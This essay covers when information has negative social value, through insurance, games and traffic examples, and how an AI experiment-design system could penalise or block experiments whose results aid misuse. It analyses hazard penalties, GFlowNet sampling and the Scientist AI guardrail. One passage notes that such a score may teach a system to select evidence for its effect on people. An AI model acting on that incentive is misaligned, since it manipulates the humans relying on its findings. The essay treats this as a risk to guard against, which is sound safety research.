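### How an announcement can destroy insurance

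In an older example, nobody intends any harm. Two people know that one of them will receive 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances. Both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of what they receive. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of 7.07. If somebody announces the winner before they have agreed, the winner has no reason to share, so each person's expected utility before the announcement is 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0). A certain payment of 25 would also have a utility of 5, so each would give up as much as 25 of their 50 to prevent the announcement.

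A partly reliable forecast also does harm. If it makes one person 90% likely to win, the two can still insure each other, but at fair odds that person will now accept no less than 90, which leaves 10 for the other. Before hearing such a forecast, each expects a utility of 6.32. In general, if one of them has a probability p of winning, their utilities add up to 10√p + 10√(1 − p). The graph of this sum is a curve that peaks at p = 0.5, and a straight line between any two points on the curve lies below it. Any forecast therefore does harm, and a more informative forecast does at least as much harm as a less informative one.

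Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, pointed out that public information can remove a chance to share risk. He argued that people who dislike risk and own different things would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved more generally that better information makes everyone worse off when people share risks in competitive markets and the economy has a "representative agent", meaning that its total demand is what one imaginary owner of all its wealth would choose. That imaginary owner is indifferent to the information, so measuring welfare by the owner's utility would not show the loss.

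Good's proof does not apply here because the announcement takes away an action, since nobody can insure against an outcome that everyone already knows. *The Value of Information*, a paper on markets for sharing risk, shows that Blackwell's theorem can fail whenever the signal changes which actions are possible. It considers futures markets and life insurance, and finds that more information is an advantage when people have no such markets.

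The harm also depends on timing. If the two people sign their agreement before the announcement, the news does them no harm. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, and so would have no reason to oppose it. But insurance contracts often come up for renewal. *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes* (Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of health insurance. If people could accurately predict their own medical needs, those who expected no expensive treatment would leave the insurance pool, and costs would rise for everyone else. An experiment that made such predictions possible could have this effect even if it also helped doctors.

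### Foreknowledge and discovery

Hirshleifer distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Foreknowledge means knowing early what will become known anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that would stay unknown if nobody looked for it, such as a property of a material or the millionth digit of pi.

His main example of foreknowledge involves a community of identical people who own corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 60%, or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to future corn but cannot store corn or grow more. Each person's expected utility, based on the logarithm of consumption, is 9.54. Someone who alone learned what the harvest would be could raise their expected utility to 10.21 by selling claims they knew to be worthless. They could raise it to 10.88 by speculating with all their wealth and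 then publishing the news so that prices moved in their favour.

If everyone learned the news at once, each person's expected utility would still be 9.54. Prices would change, but everyone would end up with the corn they already had. Although the information is worth a lot to one person, it has no value to the community, so any effort spent obtaining it would be a waste.

The result changes once people can produce something. Hirshleifer supposes that each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in a good year or a bad one. At the original prices, everyone chooses the bad year. Public news that the harvest will be good would lead them all to switch, which is a real gain. But someone who learned this privately would keep investing for a bad year and sell the resulting claims to people who had not heard the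 news. Public knowledge therefore has a social value that private knowledge lacks, which counts against keeping results secret.

Most scientific experiments aim at discovery. Hirshleifer's example is an alloy with a melting point high enough to make cheap thermonuclear power possible. The alloy will stay unknown unless someone finds it, so people have to consider both the chance that it exists and the chance that someone finds it in time. Hirshleifer thought the analysis was otherwise much the same. Publishing the discovery would redirect investment usefully, but the chance to profit from being first could still lead people to spend more on research than it is worth to society.

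Disagreement makes this worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs 100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only 5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win, and expect to gain 90 by betting on it, they will all vote to run the race and share its cost, even though they cannot all be right. Willingness to pay for an experiment is therefore poor evidence that it has positive social value.

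### Negative value in games

In game theory, information can harm the player who receives it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe two firms that make the same product. Suppose its price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, instead sees the other's output before choosing its own, the other firm, knowing this, makes 6 units. The follower's best reply is to make 3, which earns it 9, or 7 less than before, while its rival earns 18.

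Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation doesn't help the follower. The follower would gain by promising to make 4 units whatever it saw, but its rival won't believe the promise, because keeping it would cost the follower money once the rival has made 6. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that information will weaken someone's ability to commit themselves. In his example, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who wears a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so the other driver has to.

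A loss to one player is not necessarily a loss to society. In the example of the two firms, the price falls from 4 to 3 and customers gain 8.5, which is more than the firms' combined loss of 5. The examples that matter for choosing experiments are those in which society as a whole loses.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example, which they credit to Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess the colour of a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and the second hears the first player's guess. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to name the opposite colour, so each can expect $3. When both know it, both name it, and each gets $2. Both would prefer the expected $3, but that requires them to guess different colours, and neither will deliberately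 guess wrong and get nothing.

Traffic gives a similar result without bets or rivals. Suppose drivers travel from A to D through either B or C. The travel time on the roads from A to B and from C to D equals the share of drivers who use them, and the travel time on the roads from B to D and from A to C is always 1. Half the drivers take each route, and each trip takes 1.5. *On Information Controls* (2026) then supposes that a road from B to C, which takes no time to drive, has existed all along and that somebody tells the drivers about it. The road from A to B never takes more than 1, so going to C through B is never slower than going there directly. Going from B to D through C is never slower than the direct road either, for the same reason. Everyone ends up driving from A to B to C to D, and each trip now takes 2.

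The example adapts Braess's paradox, in which building a new road slows everyone down. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) found that the shape of the road network determines whether drivers can make themselves worse off by learning about additional roads. This cannot happen if the network is a chain of sections and, within each section, every route has at least one road that no other route uses. In any other network, it will happen for some set of travel times on the roads.

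Information about accidents can help when a few people have it and do harm when it spreads. In *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016) studied two parallel routes, the shorter of which sometimes has an accident. When only a small share of drivers know about an accident, they avoid that route, which benefits everyone, including the drivers who don't know. Beyond a certain share, informing more drivers no longer reduces total travel time and may increase it. In some cases, each uninformed driver would still gain by finding out, even though total travel time would rise. Drivers seeking information for their own benefit would then spread it further than is best for society.

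Telling all drivers about the state of the roads can lead to the same expected cost as telling none of them. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) proves that this happens when delays rise linearly with traffic and drivers use every route with or without the information. In the paper's example, private signals, which can send different drivers different ways, lead to a lower expected cost than either policy.

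New information can also leave someone worse off when people want to match one another's actions. In a model from *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), Ann wants her action to match both the facts and Bob's action, while Bob also wants to match Carol's. If all three receive the same public signal, Bob relies on it heavily because he knows that Carol has seen it too, and his action can end up further from the facts. This can hurt Ann more than the signal helps her if Bob strongly wants to match Carol and Ann moderately wants to match Bob.

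Better information can hurt people even when they do not affect one another's payoffs. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, consider people who decide one after another. Each has a private signal and can see what earlier people did. A signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense can leave some of them worse off, because it can change early choices in a way that reveals less to those who come later. Apart from exceptional cases, this does not happen in the simplest version of the model, which has two signals and two actions. It also would not happen if people could see the earlier signals themselves, so publishing the data behind each decision would prevent the harm.

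Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that nearly every game has a negative value of information, in the sense that some small adjustment to the noise in an information channel provides more information but lowers a player's expected utility. The noise can be adjusted in many directions, and such an adjustment exists unless the player's expected utility and the chosen measure of information rise fastest in exactly the same direction, which is rare. Under a further condition, which often holds when the noise can vary in more ways than there are players, a single adjustment can increase the information and harm every player.

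This result is weaker than it sounds. It holds even for a lone decision-maker, because someone can make a test better at detecting things that don't matter while making it slightly worse at detecting what does. It does not contradict Blackwell, whose theorem covers only changes that amount to adding noise to the whole signal or removing noise from it. The result shows that no single measure of the amount of information can guarantee that more is better. Together with the examples above, it shows that harm is possible, but not how often real experiments cause it.

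### When more information cannot hurt

The value of information is non-negative if everyone in a group wants the same thing and they can agree on the best joint plan. They could always choose to carry on as before, so the group is like Good's lone decision-maker. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel cite work by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya that extends Blackwell's ranking to such teams.

Information can be harmless even when people's interests are not identical. *Positive value of information in games* considers games in which, once the players have the information, one combination of payoffs is best for all of them. No equilibrium with less information can then give any player more than this. The condition is also close to necessary. If a set of possible payoffs has no such combination, one can construct a game with those payoffs in which some player does better with less information. The treatment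 example fails the condition because no outcome is best for both the agency and the second actor.

Osborne's textbook suggests that information also does no harm to its recipient if nobody else knows they have it. If the follower could see its rival's output in secret, the rival would still make 4 units, the follower's best output would still be 4, and both would earn 16. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, because the other players' knowledge changes as well. If both situations are treated as parts of a single larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed cannot be worse off in equilibrium. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* finds that information can have negative value for a decision-maker who acquires it publicly.

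Neyman's result rules out harm only to the person who gets the information. Hirshleifer's secret speculator gains entirely at other people's expense. A misuser who secretly obtained the result of the virus test would also be no worse off for having it, and the misuser's victims would have no warning.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows the player has it. The opponent is already doing everything possible to keep the player's payoff down, and so cannot respond with anything worse. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended this result to a wide class of games. The total payoff in a zero-sum game never changes, so information has no value to the two players together. Misuse of a scientific result is rarely zero-sum, since an attacker may gain little from an attack that does great harm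 to its victims.

A government can also change how people respond. Balcan and colleagues study systems whose parts have different owners, such as a road network that several authorities maintain. An owner may refuse a free public inspection because they may have to pay for the repair if it shows that their part is broken. A repair subsidy can remove this reason to refuse, though finding the cheapest subsidy is computationally hard in large systems. A subsidy is unlikely to dissuade a determined attacker, but restricting the materials an attacker needs could have a similar effect. If the second actor could not act on the finding, the perfect test of the treatment would be worth 3 again.

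### The net social value of an experiment

The difference in W before and after an experiment already gives its net social value. For practical purposes, it helps to separate the ways in which a result y changes what people do:

Net social value of d = Σ p(y given d) × [b(y) + s(y) − m(y)]

Here b(y) is the benefit from better decisions by people who use the result for ordinary purposes, s(y) is the harm that defenders prevent because they know the result, and m(y) is the harm that misusers add because they know it. Each term is a change from what would have happened without the experiment, so m(y) excludes misuse that would have occurred anyway. The benefit b(y) can be negative, as it is for the drivers who learn about the road from B to C.

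In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a framework for weighing the last two terms when researchers decide whether to publish. They deliberately left out benefits such as economic growth and better quality of life, and warned that a publication might be worthwhile even if it helps attackers more than defenders. A system would make the opposite mistake, counting only the benefits, if it scored a public experiment by how much it would improve the agency's own decision.

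How much defenders gain from new knowledge depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it and what it costs to put in place. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with physical locks. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates can then deliver the fix to everyone. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Scientists can develop vaccines against some viruses fairly quickly but still have none for HIV.

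In the treatment example, the perfect public test has an expected benefit of 3 and an expected harm from misuse of 5. Its net value is zero if defenders who know the result can prevent 40% of that harm. If they could prevent all of it, the test would be worth 3, the same as if there were no second actor.

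## The view that the hazard belongs inside the objective

Expected information gain can rank a harmful public test above a useful one. The simplest fix is to subtract from each design's score a penalty for the harm that design is likely to cause. The system could still choose a dangerous experiment, but only if the extra information outweighed the extra harm.

### Subtracting expected harm from information gain

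The hazard function, h(y), is the extra expected harm if the experiment shows y, compared with not running the experiment. The penalised score of a design is

S(d) = EIG(d) − λ × Σ p(y given d) × h(y)

where the sum runs over the possible results. The exchange rate λ is the number of nats that one unit of expected harm cancels. For the perfect public test of the treatment, the calculation has four steps.

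1. Estimate h(y) for each result. If the test shows that the treatment works, the second actor misuses the finding, so h is 10. If the test shows that it does not work, the second actor does nothing, so h is 0.
2. Average these values over the result distribution. Each result has a probability of 50%, so the expected harm is 5.
3. Multiply by the exchange rate. If λ is 0.1, the hazard penalty is 0.5 nats.
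4. Subtract the penalty from the expected information gain, which leaves 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193.

In the notation used for net social value, h(y) is m(y) − s(y), the harm that misusers add minus the harm that defenders prevent. The ordinary benefits b(y) do not appear because information gain replaces them.

The Scientist AI's experiment generator could learn this score with one change to its training, which is to subtract λh(y) from the logarithm that labels each simulated result. The average label would then be the penalised score instead of the expected information gain. For the perfect test with λ at 0.1, the label would be −0.307 when the treatment works and 0.693 when it does not, and the average is again 0.193. However, many simulations would be needed to capture rare dangers. If one result in a hundred is disastrous, there is a 37% chance that 100 simulations will include no disastrous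 result.

No published system seems to use this score against misuse, but its parts are familiar. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, note that the decision to run an experiment may depend on its risks and costs, and suggest using information gain per unit of cost as the reward. Dividing by harm works less well than dividing by monetary cost, because a ratio of positive numbers is never negative, so no experiment would score worse than doing nothing. Also, a result that helps defenders has a negative h, which could make the denominator negative and the ranking meaningless.

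Subtraction avoids both problems, and *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes a score of almost the required form. It weighs expected information gain against the average of log p*(y) over the result distribution, where p* is a probability distribution that favours more desirable results. Making p*(y) proportional to exp(−λh(y)) gives the penalised score, apart from a constant that is the same for all designs with the same possible results. If λ is 0.1, p* for a result with an h of 10 is 37% of its value for a harmless one. The paper uses the log p* term to avoid slow tasks and to favour treatments that seem to work, so the preferences in that term concern what happens during the experiment.

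*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out a different ideal, in which the system minimises the total expected cost of settling a question, and cost covers more than money. Including harm in that cost would change which experiments the system chooses. But the process ends only when nobody needs to tell the remaining hypotheses apart, so the system could never decide to leave a question open. Even if the answer itself were dangerous, the system would look for the lowest-cost way to reach it.

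### Harm compared with what?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that penalising an AI system for side effects raises the problem of choosing a baseline for measuring change. For an experiment, the natural baseline is what would have happened if nobody had run it. Without this comparison, the score would penalise an experiment for revealing a threat that already exists.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common bacterium has become resistant to the standard antibiotic. If it has and nobody notices, the harm will be 40. If a perfect test reveals the resistance, hospitals will change drugs and the harm will be 10. The expected harm is therefore 4 without the test and 1 with it. Because the test reduces expected harm by 3, its penalty should be negative, which adds 3λ to its score. A score that counted all the harm that followed the test would instead give it a penalty of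 1.

The comparison also has to be made separately for each result. If the bacterium is resistant, the harm when hospitals know this should be compared with the harm when they don't. This gives −30 for discovering resistance and 0 for an all-clear. Subtracting the overall baseline of 4 from the harm after each result instead gives +6 and −4, which makes the discovery look harmful even though it prevents 30 units of harm. Both methods average to −3, so the choice between them matters only for penalties that depend on more than the average. With a penalty based on the worst results, the second method could cause the test to be rejected because of its most useful finding.

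### Ranking three designs

Suppose a system can run one of three experiments and will publish the result. Two test the treatment, and the third is the 90% test of the rust coating, which nobody can misuse.

| Public experiment | Expected information gain (nats) | Expected harm | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.065 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test of the treatment | 0.693 | 5 | 0.443 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
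| 90% test of the treatment | 0.368 | 5 | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.132 |
| 90% test of the coating | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Any positive λ gives the two 90% tests different scores, even though their information gain is the same. The perfect test scores highest until λ reaches 0.065, which is the difference in information gain (0.325 nats) divided by the difference in expected harm (5). Above that, the coating test scores highest. At 0.1, the 90% test of the treatment has a negative score, so a system with no other experiment available would run nothing. A system that maximises information gain would never refuse an informative experiment.

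The penalty can also lead a system to choose a safer version of the same experiment. The one-sided test of the treatment can prove that the treatment does not work, but it never makes anyone 70% sure that it does. This test gains 0.256 nats and causes no misuse, and it scores higher than the perfect test once λ exceeds 0.087.

Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, derive the same switching formula for a robot that maps hazards, such as mines or radiation, that could destroy it. One of their scores for a path is the expected information gain minus a weight times the probability that a hazard will destroy the robot along the way. They simulated runs of 40 deployments on a 15-by-15 grid. With no penalty, the planner removed an average of 41.7 nats of uncertainty and lost an average of 14.6 robots per run. With a weight of 2, it removed 38.9 nats,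 or 7% less, and lost 8.0 robots, or 45% fewer.

The trade would probably be less favourable when the hazard is misuse. A destroyed robot stops making observations, so a planner that avoids danger also avoids losing some information. But a laboratory whose published result helps an attacker can go on collecting data, and it won't be able to tell from its own records that the penalty was too low.

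### Who sets the exchange rate

Srivastava and colleagues recommend setting the weight separately for each mission, according to how much risk is tolerable, with the help of simulations or data from earlier missions. That is reasonable when the people who choose the weight also own the robots. But a laboratory setting a penalty for misuse would mostly be weighing harm to strangers. If it counted only a tenth of that harm, it would use a λ of 0.0065 instead of 0.065 and would choose the perfect test. This is a reason for a funder or regulator to set λ, or at least to approve it.

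*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes the problem of choosing experiments when AI can generate millions of plausible hypotheses and thousands of defensible designs. Information gain, risk, cost and relevance all bear on the choice and can favor different experiments. For example, a rare event with serious consequences may deserve study even if the expected information gain is modest. People cannot weigh thousands of designs one at a time, so somebody has to set the weights in the score in advance, and those weights will settle most of these conflicts.

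An alternative is to postpone the choice of λ. Jain and colleagues describe a version of the GFlowNet that learns to generate good candidates for many weightings of several objectives at once. A committee could compare the best designs for several values of λ before choosing one. The list of designs would include the most informative dangerous experiments, so it would need protection.

A deeper problem is that nats are a poor measure of what information is worth. If λ is 0.065, one nat counts as about 15 units of welfare, whatever it is about. A perfect answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gains 0.693 nats, so the score stays positive as long as the expected harm is below 10.7. An experiment that identifies which of 1,000 equally likely variants of a virus spreads most easily gains 6.9 nats, so its score stays positive as long as the expected harm is below 106. The system would accept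 ten times as much harm because the question has more possible answers, even though the answer might be no more useful. Setting λ separately for each field would help, but whoever set it would need to know what information is worth in that field.

### Maximising net social value directly

Anyone who knew that could rank designs by their net social value instead of in nats. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) develops a general method for doing this. The experimenter has their own beliefs and their own view of which outcomes are good, but someone else acts on the data according to a rule the experimenter cannot change. The rule might be a regulator's statistical test or an already trained image classifier. The method simulates a state of the world and the data a design would produce, applies the rule to the data, and records the experimenter's loss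 from the resulting action. The average of these losses is the "usage risk", and the method searches for the design that minimises it.

Iqbal and Rainforth split the usage risk into two parts. One is the expected loss if the experimenter could choose the best action for each possible set of data. The other, the "incompatibility cost", is the extra loss that arises because someone else chooses. The treatment example fits this scheme if the agency and the second actor together count as the rule and the experimenter's goal is expected welfare. The perfect test would raise welfare by 3 if the experimenter could control both actors. But it also raises the incompatibility cost from 0 to 5, because the second actor starts to act on the finding, so the net value is −2.

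They also prove that, for a rule that depends only on the posterior, more information in Blackwell's sense is always safe if and only if the expected loss under the rule, plotted against the probabilities, never bends upwards. This is the same condition as for the welfare graph W, turned upside down because a loss replaces a gain. When the condition fails, no score that consists only of an expected reduction in uncertainty can reproduce the true ranking, whether it measures uncertainty by entropy or in some other way.

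This result does not apply to the penalised score, because h(y) can jump when a belief crosses a misuser's threshold, and no measure of uncertainty jumps in this way. In the treatment example, any λ above 0.139 ranks the public tests and the option of running no test in the order of their net social values. This agreement is partly luck, because information gain can be a poor guide to benefits, as the coating tests showed, and no penalty for harm can correct that.

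In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's experiments, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and will accept the batch only if at least 80% sure it is good. A policy trained on the usage risk made 96% of its first five inspections in those four zones, compared with 15% for a policy trained as if the manufacturer would make the final decision. The first policy's average loss was 0.265, compared with 0.432 for a policy that maximised information gain and 0.524 for random inspection. The improvement came from predicting what would change the consumer's mind. None of the experiments includes a misuser, but the method requires only a decision rule that it can simulate, and that rule may belong to someone whose interests conflict with the experimenter's.

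If the experimenter does not know who will use the data, the system can either average over the possible rules or prepare for the worst one. Averaging can change whether a test is worth running. Suppose the second actor's threshold, instead of being 70%, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With no test, everyone is 50% sure that the treatment works, so there is a 50% chance that the second actor acts, and the expected harm is 5. With a perfect public test, the actor acts whenever the treatment works, and the expected harm is still 5. The test is therefore worth 3, because it adds no misuse on average. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that uncertainty about the rule can sometimes restore the guarantee that more information does not hurt, provided the data reveal nothing about which rule applies. Preparing for the worst rule would still mean assuming a threshold that makes the test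 harmful.

The main argument for keeping the benefit in nats is that people often don't know what a scientific result will be worth. A system that maximised net social value might give basic research a benefit of almost zero, because nobody could name a decision it would improve, and a very small hazard would then rule it out. The penalised score measures harm in welfare and benefit in nats. This is inconsistent, but it gives some value to knowledge with no known use.

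A policy that scores experiments by how other people respond may also learn to choose evidence for its effect on them, as the manufacturer's policy did. A hazard penalty creates some of the same incentive, since a system can raise its score by prompting defenders to act. This incentive fits poorly with a Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals in the outside world.

### Certain losses and rare disasters

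Any penalty on average harm treats a certain harm of 5 and a 1% chance of a harm of 500 as equal. Many people would consider the second worse, since a society can absorb a small loss but may not recover from a very large one.

A penalty can distinguish a certain harm of 5 from a 1% chance of a harm of 500 if it uses the mean of the worst cases, which statisticians call average value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk. For the certain harm, the mean of the worst 5% of cases is 5. For the 1% chance, a fifth of the worst 5% of cases bring a harm of 500 and the rest bring none, so the mean is 100. If λ is 0.065, the penalties are 0.325 and 6.5 nats. The second penalty depends heavily on the choice of 5%, because the mean harm would be 500 over the worst 1% of cases and 10 over the worst half.

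This measure depends only on the tail. Suppose two experiments each have a 5% chance of a harm of 100. If the first otherwise does no harm and the second otherwise does a harm of 90, they still have the same tail mean. A designer who cares about disasters would therefore want to penalise the average harm as well.

Srivastava and colleagues use a milder adjustment from behavioural economics that gives extra weight to small probabilities. At one of their settings, a 1% probability counts as 3.4%, while a 100% probability is unchanged. The penalty for the 1% chance of 500 would then be based on 16.8 instead of 5. In their simulations, applying this adjustment to the penalty reduced the number of robots lost to hazards from 8.0 to 3.2, but it also cut the information gained by more than half, from 38.9 nats to 18.5.

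Penalising variance is easier to compute but can give absurd results. Suppose the penalty is the average harm plus half its variance. An experiment certain to do a harm of 5 has no variance, so its penalty is 5. An experiment with an equal chance of doing a harm of 5 or none has an average of 2.5 and a variance of 6.25, so its penalty is about 5.6. The system would choose the certain harm, although the other experiment is never worse and is better half the time.

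Statisticians have recently built measures of this kind into experimental design, though for other purposes. In *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, Shen and Huan (2026) subtracted a multiple of the variance of information gain from its expected value, to avoid experiments that are informative on average but may teach very little. When they tried to locate the source of a contaminant, for example, their method found designs with much steadier gains and competitive averages. They acknowledge that variance lacks some desirable properties of a risk measure, and chose it because it is simple to compute. For the perfect test of the treatment, their penalty would be zero even though one of the two results leads to misuse, because both results gain 0.693 nats.

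*Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Jakeman, White and colleagues, September 2026) concentrates on predictions with serious consequences, such as whether pollution will exceed a legal limit. Its method lets the designer express an attitude to risk in three places, when measuring the uncertainty in each prediction, when combining predictions for different locations, and when combining the possible sets of data. In a test on placing water-quality sensors, its designs did much better than those chosen by expected information gain, which did no better than a random allocation. A tail measure of h(y) would belong in the third place, since it summarises what could happen across possible results. But the method measures how uncertain predictions remain, and assumes that reducing this uncertainty is good.

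*Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what these measures add with two ecological cases. The first is a test for disease at a site where conservationists might release frogs. The test raises the expected population by about 10 frogs. It has a 60% chance of a negative result, which leads to a better decision and about 17 more frogs, and a 40% chance of changing nothing, which might lead a cautious manager to skip it. In the second case, the best trial release of turtles raises expected survival by only 3% but has a 94% chance of improving the design of the full reintroduction.

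Akinlotan and colleagues compare the best action after each result with what the manager would otherwise have done, so a result's value can be zero but never negative, and the worst outcome in their analysis is a wasted test. The same techniques could account for misuse only if someone added a hazard function, which none of these studies includes.

### A penalty borrowed from privacy research

Estimating h(y) requires predicting how people will respond to each result, but privacy research offers a penalty that doesn't need this prediction. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) considers someone who wants to share useful data without revealing a related secret. That person releases an altered version that keeps at least a required amount of information about the original data and reveals as little as possible about the secret,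 with both amounts measured as mutual information. One of the paper's algorithms starts with the full data and repeatedly merges two possible outputs into one, choosing the pair whose merger hides most about the secret while keeping the required amount of information about the original data.

Applied to experiments, this suggests the score

information gain about the question − μ × information gain about a hazardous variable

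where μ is another weight. The designer only has to name a dangerous subject, such as what makes a virus spread, and the system avoids learning about it. The merging algorithm also suggests a way to design instruments. A laboratory that needs to know whether samples are safe to handle could use a test that reports only "safe" or "unsafe", instead of one that ranks the unsafe samples by how easily they spread.

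The approach works best when the useful and dangerous facts are separate. If a vaccine's shelf life is unrelated to how the virus spreads, an experiment can measure shelf life without revealing anything about spread. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, worked out when perfect secrecy is possible for variables that are related. If the useful variable has no more possible values than the secret one, any useful release reveals something about the secret unless some feature of the useful variable has the same average whatever the secret is.

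The penalty is much less helpful when the dangerous fact is the one under study. In the virus test, the question and the hazardous variable are the same, so the score is (1 − μ) times the information gain. If μ is below 1, the ranking is the same as with no penalty. If μ is above 1, the ranking is reversed, and an experiment that yields no information scores highest.

The privacy penalty's other flaw is that mutual information measures how much people learn about a danger, whether the news is good or bad, so the penalty can discourage learning that a virus is harmless as much as learning how to make it spread. For example, the mirror image of the one-sided test of the treatment has a 28.5% chance of proving that the treatment works and otherwise leaves people only 30.1% sure that it does. Each test reveals 0.256 nats, so the penalty is the same for both. But the one-sided test never leads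 to misuse and is worth 1.71, while its mirror image leads to misuse whenever it proves that the treatment works, and is worth −2.

Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that a small leak limits how much an adversary can gain from better guesses about the secret. If the adversary's loss from errors never exceeds L in absolute value, the gain is at most 2√2 × L × √(leak in nats). This bound guarantees a gain below a tenth of L only if the leak is below 0.00125 nats.

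But that limits only the adversary's gain, and the victims' loss can be far larger. Suppose everyone is 69% sure that the treatment works, and a weak public test is equally likely to move them to 68% or 70%. The test reveals only about 0.0002 nats. The second actor acts at 70%, so the expected harm is 5, the same as for the perfect test starting from even odds. A penalty based on h(y) would reflect this harm if the estimate of h were accurate.

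### Sampling designs by their score

So far, the system has chosen the design with the highest score. The experiment generator proposed for the Scientist AI would instead sample designs, with higher-scoring ones coming up more often. Jain and colleagues explain that when a score is only a rough guide to what people want, a variety of good candidates is safer than a single one that may have scored highest because of an error. This variety is a drawback if some of the candidates are dangerous.

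A GFlowNet needs a reward that is never negative, but the penalised score can be. A common way to convert such a score is to use exp(S/T) as the reward, where T is a positive number that controls how strongly the generator favours high scores. The reward for a design is then

exp(EIG/T) × exp(−λ × expected harm/T)

The second factor shrinks as the expected harm grows, but it never reaches zero. If T is 1, the three designs in the ranking come up in these proportions:

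| Public experiment | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test of the treatment | 40.9% | 34.3% | 0.9% |
| 90% test of the treatment | 29.6% | 24.8% | 0.7% |
| 90% test of the coating | 29.6% | 40.9% | 98.4% |

With λ at 0.1, a system that picked the highest score would always choose the coating test, but the generator would still propose one of the two harmful tests 59% of the time, compared with 70% without a penalty. Raising λ to 1 cuts this to 1.6%, but 100 independent proposals would still have an 80% chance of including at least one harmful test. Lowering T has a similar effect to raising λ, but reduces variety among the safe designs.

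The number of dangerous designs also matters. Suppose that for every harmless experiment like the coating test, there were 1,000 different ones as informative and harmful as the perfect test of the treatment. Even with λ at 1, about 90% of the generator's proposals would be harmful, because the small probabilities of proposing each harmful experiment add up. This could happen in virology, for example, if there are many ways to modify a virus and most of the informative ones are risky.

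A designer could set the reward to zero whenever the penalised score is negative. With λ at 0.1, that would remove the 90% test of the treatment but leave the perfect test, whose score is still positive. A trained network also wouldn't follow the rule exactly. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes a generator that samples only approximately in proportion to its reward and often learns from an estimate of that reward, so it could still propose a design whose true reward is zero. To be sure that nobody runs such a design, someone would have to check each proposal.

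## The view that a separate limit should block dangerous experiments

If someone has to check every proposal anyway, a designer could leave harm out of the score. The generator would propose the most informative experiments it could find, and a separate filter would reject any whose estimated harm, or chance of harm, exceeds a fixed limit.

### How the Scientist AI guardrail works

Bengio and colleagues chose this arrangement, with the Scientist AI itself as the guardrail. People write a safety rule in ordinary language, and the guardrail then works in three steps.

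1. It works out the plausible interpretations of the rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposal violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the proposal if this probability is above a threshold.

The second step makes the guardrail cautious when a rule is vague. Suppose the rule is "do not endanger the public" and the proposal is the virus test. One interpretation forbids letting the virus escape, which has a 2% chance of happening. Another forbids producing a result that would help somebody spread the virus, which has a 50% chance. The test has at least a 50% chance of violating at least one interpretation, so a threshold of 30% would block it. If the guardrail instead averaged the two probabilities, the figure would be 26% and the test would go ahead.

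After a rejection, the system can refer the decision to people or fall back on a simpler AI with a narrower range of actions. A second Scientist AI can also check the first when the stakes are high. Until a full Scientist AI exists, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models to do the checking.

Some AI research agents already have a filter of this kind. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety module that checks an agent's work at several stages. Before an experiment, the module receives the plan, the tools the agent intends to use and any warnings from an earlier stage, which call for closer scrutiny. It looks for hazardous reagents, unsafe settings and products that someone could misuse, then assigns a risk level and recommends an action. Before publication, it also checks the draft paper for details such as synthesis routes and exploit code.

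### The case for a limit

A limit on expected harm blocks some experiments however informative they are. With λ at 0.065, the penalised score allowed an expected harm of up to 106 for the question about 1,000 virus variants. A limit of 4 would block that experiment whether it gained 7 nats or 700. A limit is most attractive for harms that no discovery could make up for.

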